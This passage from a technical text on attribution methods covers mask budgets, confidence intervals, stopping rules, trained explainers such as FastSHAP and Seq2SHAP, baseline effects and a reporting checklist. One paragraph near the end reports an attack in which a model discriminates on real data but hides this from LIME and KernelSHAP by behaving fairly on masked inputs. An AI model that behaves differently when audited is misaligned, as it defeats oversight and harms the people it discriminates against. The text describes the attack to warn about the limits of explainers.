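4. Calculate the number of further masks, called perturbations-to-go:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

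For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The 4 comes from hiding features with probability one half, as in the earlier formula for the difference of means. With s² = 0.04 and π̄ = 0.5, the explainer needs about 290 masks beyond the first 200 if W = 0.05, and about 12,100 beyond the first 200 if W = 0.01. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in this formula it is half the width.

Across the data sets and image classes tested, the 95% intervals computed from 100 masks contained the attribution computed from 10,000 masks 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. In a test on images of the digit 4, the predicted number of extra masks needed varied from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings. Using the same number of masks for all those images would have been too few for some and more than necessary for others.

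The prediction requires only the first S evaluations, which are also used in the final explanation, but it depends on those evaluations being representative. If many sentences in a prompt repeat the same fact, the first masks may never hide them all at once, which is also a weakness of ContextCite. BayesLIME would then produce narrow intervals around zero and predict that no more masks were needed.

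### Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first pass

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% error rate for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. Many users instead add samples until a check succeeds, and each additional check is another opportunity to succeed by chance.

Suppose features B and C have exactly equal attributions. An explainer compares them after every 1,000 masks, up to 10,000, and stops as soon as the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. It will incorrectly rank one above the other about 19% of the time. With no limit on the number of masks, it would eventually make this error almost every time.

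The simplest remedy is to use the pilot sample only to choose the budget, then draw a new sample and check it once. Another is to plan the number of checks and divide the error rate among them. With ten checks at a 0.5% error rate each, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.81, so an interval of the same width needs about twice as many masks. Doubling the sample between checks also helps, because going from 1,000 to 64,000 masks then takes only seven checks.

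S-LIME uses the same threshold each time it tests a larger sample. At the 5% level, two exactly tied candidates pass a single test about 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one pass across five independent samples is about 10%. In practice, S-LIME may run few tests, because a near-tie makes it increase the sample sharply and soon reach the maximum sample size.

Stopping when the attributions no longer change is also unreliable. An average changes less as the sample grows, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Adding 100 masks to 10,000 typically changes an estimate by a tenth of its error, so a user who stops when the change falls below 0.001 may still have an error of about 0.01.

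### Trained explainers and the break-even point

A trained explainer is a neural network that predicts attributions directly, so most of the computation happens once, during training. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues presented in 2022, trains the network on many inputs x by minimising KernelSHAP's error averaged over all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[\left(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat a_i(x)\right)^2\right]$$

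The subsets S come from KernelSHAP's sampling distribution, and $\hat a_i(x)$ is the network's attribution for feature i. FastSHAP then adds the same amount to each attribution so that they sum to the right total. Training requires no precomputed explanations, but it does require scoring new masks throughout.

Scoring new masks at every step takes a lot of compute for a large model. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, developed Seq2SHAP for models that answer questions about images. It scores 512 masks once for each training input, estimates Shapley values from the scores by regression, and trains a small network to predict those values from the model's internal activations. In their tests, this network learned from roughly 9,760 inputs, so scoring the masks took about 5 million evaluations.

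The number of explanations needed to recover this cost is

$$N = \frac{\text{evaluations used in training}}{\text{evaluations per sampled explanation} - \text{evaluations per trained explanation}}$$

Seq2SHAP uses two runs of the model per explanation, plus one run of the small network.

| Alternative to Seq2SHAP | Break-even number of explanations |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 masks | about 3,300 |
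| KernelSHAP, 512 masks | about 9,800 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | about 25,000 |

These figures exclude the network's training time, so the true break-even points are higher. Training must also be repeated whenever a change to the model requires a new explainer.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues report that Seq2SHAP takes 0.13 seconds per explanation, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 masks. They judged its accuracy by a score for how strongly an answer depends on the text rather than the image. On two data sets, Seq2SHAP's scores correlated at 0.989 and 0.991 with those from 1,500 masks. But KernelSHAP with 200 masks reached 0.994 and 0.996, so the last row of the table is the fairest comparison for this purpose. These correlations don't show that each attribution is accurate, because the score averages over many features and some of their errors cancel.

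Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, object that the quality of the copied explanations limits any explainer trained to imitate them. Bias in those explanations certainly limits the explainer, because the network also learns the bias. Random errors are less of a problem because they can average out over many training inputs.

Their own method, FEX, learns from the model's scores without copying another explainer, but it still needs an attribution rule, which divides each subset's score equally among the visible features and adds up each feature's shares. In the film-review example, "dreadful" and "awful" would each get 2.33 before rescaling, and "Tuesday" would get 1.33 even though the model ignores it.

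### Sampling only where the trained explainer looks poor

Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine the two approaches in Selective Explanations:

1. Train an explainer to predict attributions in one pass.
2. Give each input an uncertainty score that estimates how poor its explanation will be.
3. Set a threshold so that a chosen share of inputs, such as 80%, receive the one-pass explanation.
4. For the other inputs, also run a sampling method and report a weighted average of the two results.

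One uncertainty score is how much the attributions vary across several copies of the explainer trained with different seeds. The other is the output of a second network trained to predict the squared difference between the one-pass explanation and a sampled one.

If a sampled explanation takes 1,000 evaluations and a one-pass explanation takes one, sampling for 20% of inputs takes 201 evaluations per input on average. This saves 799 evaluations per input instead of 999, so it takes about 25% more explanations to save as much compute as training used.

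The weighted average can be more accurate than either explanation alone. If the trained explainer has a mean squared error of 0.3, the sampled explanation has 0.1 and their errors are uncorrelated, the best mixture gives the trained explainer a weight of 0.25 and has an error of 0.075. Monteiro Paes and colleagues fit these weights on a separate set of inputs, grouped by uncertainty. In their example of a negative restaurant review, the trained explainer missed the words "not amazing". Mixing in a sampled explanation recovered them and reduced the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

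Both uncertainty scores can miss a poor explanation. Copies trained on the same data may agree because they make the same mistake. The second network learns from sampled explanations that contain errors, so it may flag inputs whose explanations are hard to estimate by sampling instead of those the trained explainer gets wrong.

### What more samples leave unchanged

The main objection to all these methods is that they address only sampling error. Even with unlimited samples, the attribution may describe the model poorly because of the baseline, the unnatural masked inputs or the attribution rule. Suppose the estimate converges to a value 0.05 away from the one the user wants, and its standard error after 400 evaluations is also 0.05. The typical total error is then about 0.071. Increasing the budget a hundredfold, to 40,000 evaluations, reduces it only to about 0.050.

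Slack and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method. As the number of masks grows, the uncertainty about the attributions shrinks to zero, but the mismatch between the linear surrogate and the model remains. A coefficient can therefore have a very narrow interval even when the surrogate fits the model badly.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured the effect of the baseline by hiding features in six different ways, with 1,000 masks for each of 100 images. A positive score means that the inputs move the answer towards the model's output without the image. On wrong answers, the average score was +0.181 when they blocked the model's attention to the hidden parts and −0.154 when they replaced those parts with an average embedding. The ranking of the images changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.947 between attention blocking and each other method. The choice of baseline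 would therefore matter more to users who rely on the score's sign than to those who only compare images.

Masked inputs also make it possible to hide a model's discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Sampling more masks would only make the false explanation more stable.

Extra precision seems to have little value for some uses, even when sampling error is the only concern. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models that answer questions about images to rely on the regions people had marked as important. This required estimating the importance of regions during training, and they varied the number of extra model passes used for each estimate. With a SHAP-based estimate, accuracy was 71.05% with two passes, 71.18% with 15 and 71.18% with 30. With Expected Gradients,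 a gradient-based method, accuracy fell slightly, from 71.80% to 71.54%.

Ying and colleagues were surprised that more computation did not help. They point out that training uses many importance estimates, so each one can be rough. Errors in individual estimates can largely cancel, as they do when a researcher averages explanations over many prompts. Two passes may still be too few for a person reading a single explanation.

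### What a report of an explanation should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They recommend that studies using sampling methods report the number of samples, the random seeds, estimates of the variance and, where feasible, evidence of convergence. The other items cover choices that more samples can't correct.

The table applies it to an invented explanation of an image classifier.

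| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Classifier version 3, probability of "sheep" |
| Features and display | 49 square patches, signed values, no smoothing |
| Baseline | Hidden patches become grey |
| Masks | Each patch visible with probability one half |
| Attribution rule and its properties | Banzhaf value from the difference of means; values need not add up to the score |
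| Samples and error | Ten runs of 2,000 masks with seeds 1 to 10; standard error of at most 0.007 |
| Convergence | Same top patch in all runs; second and third patches too close to rank |
| Sanity check | Map changes when random weights replace the trained ones |
| Faithfulness | Area under the deletion curve, using grey patches |
| Known weaknesses | Training photographs contained no grey patches |

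A report should also give the stopping rule, the number of times it was checked, and whether the explainer reached its sampling limit. For a trained explainer, it should give the training data, the compute used for training, and the error on held-out inputs.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and their treatment of hidden features. The next step is to measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The user should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

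One of their own worked examples, a TreeSHAP explanation of a credit-risk model, has no sampling error, and its entry on samples is "exact computation". Under known weaknesses, they still warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the explanation may understate the two features' joint effect.
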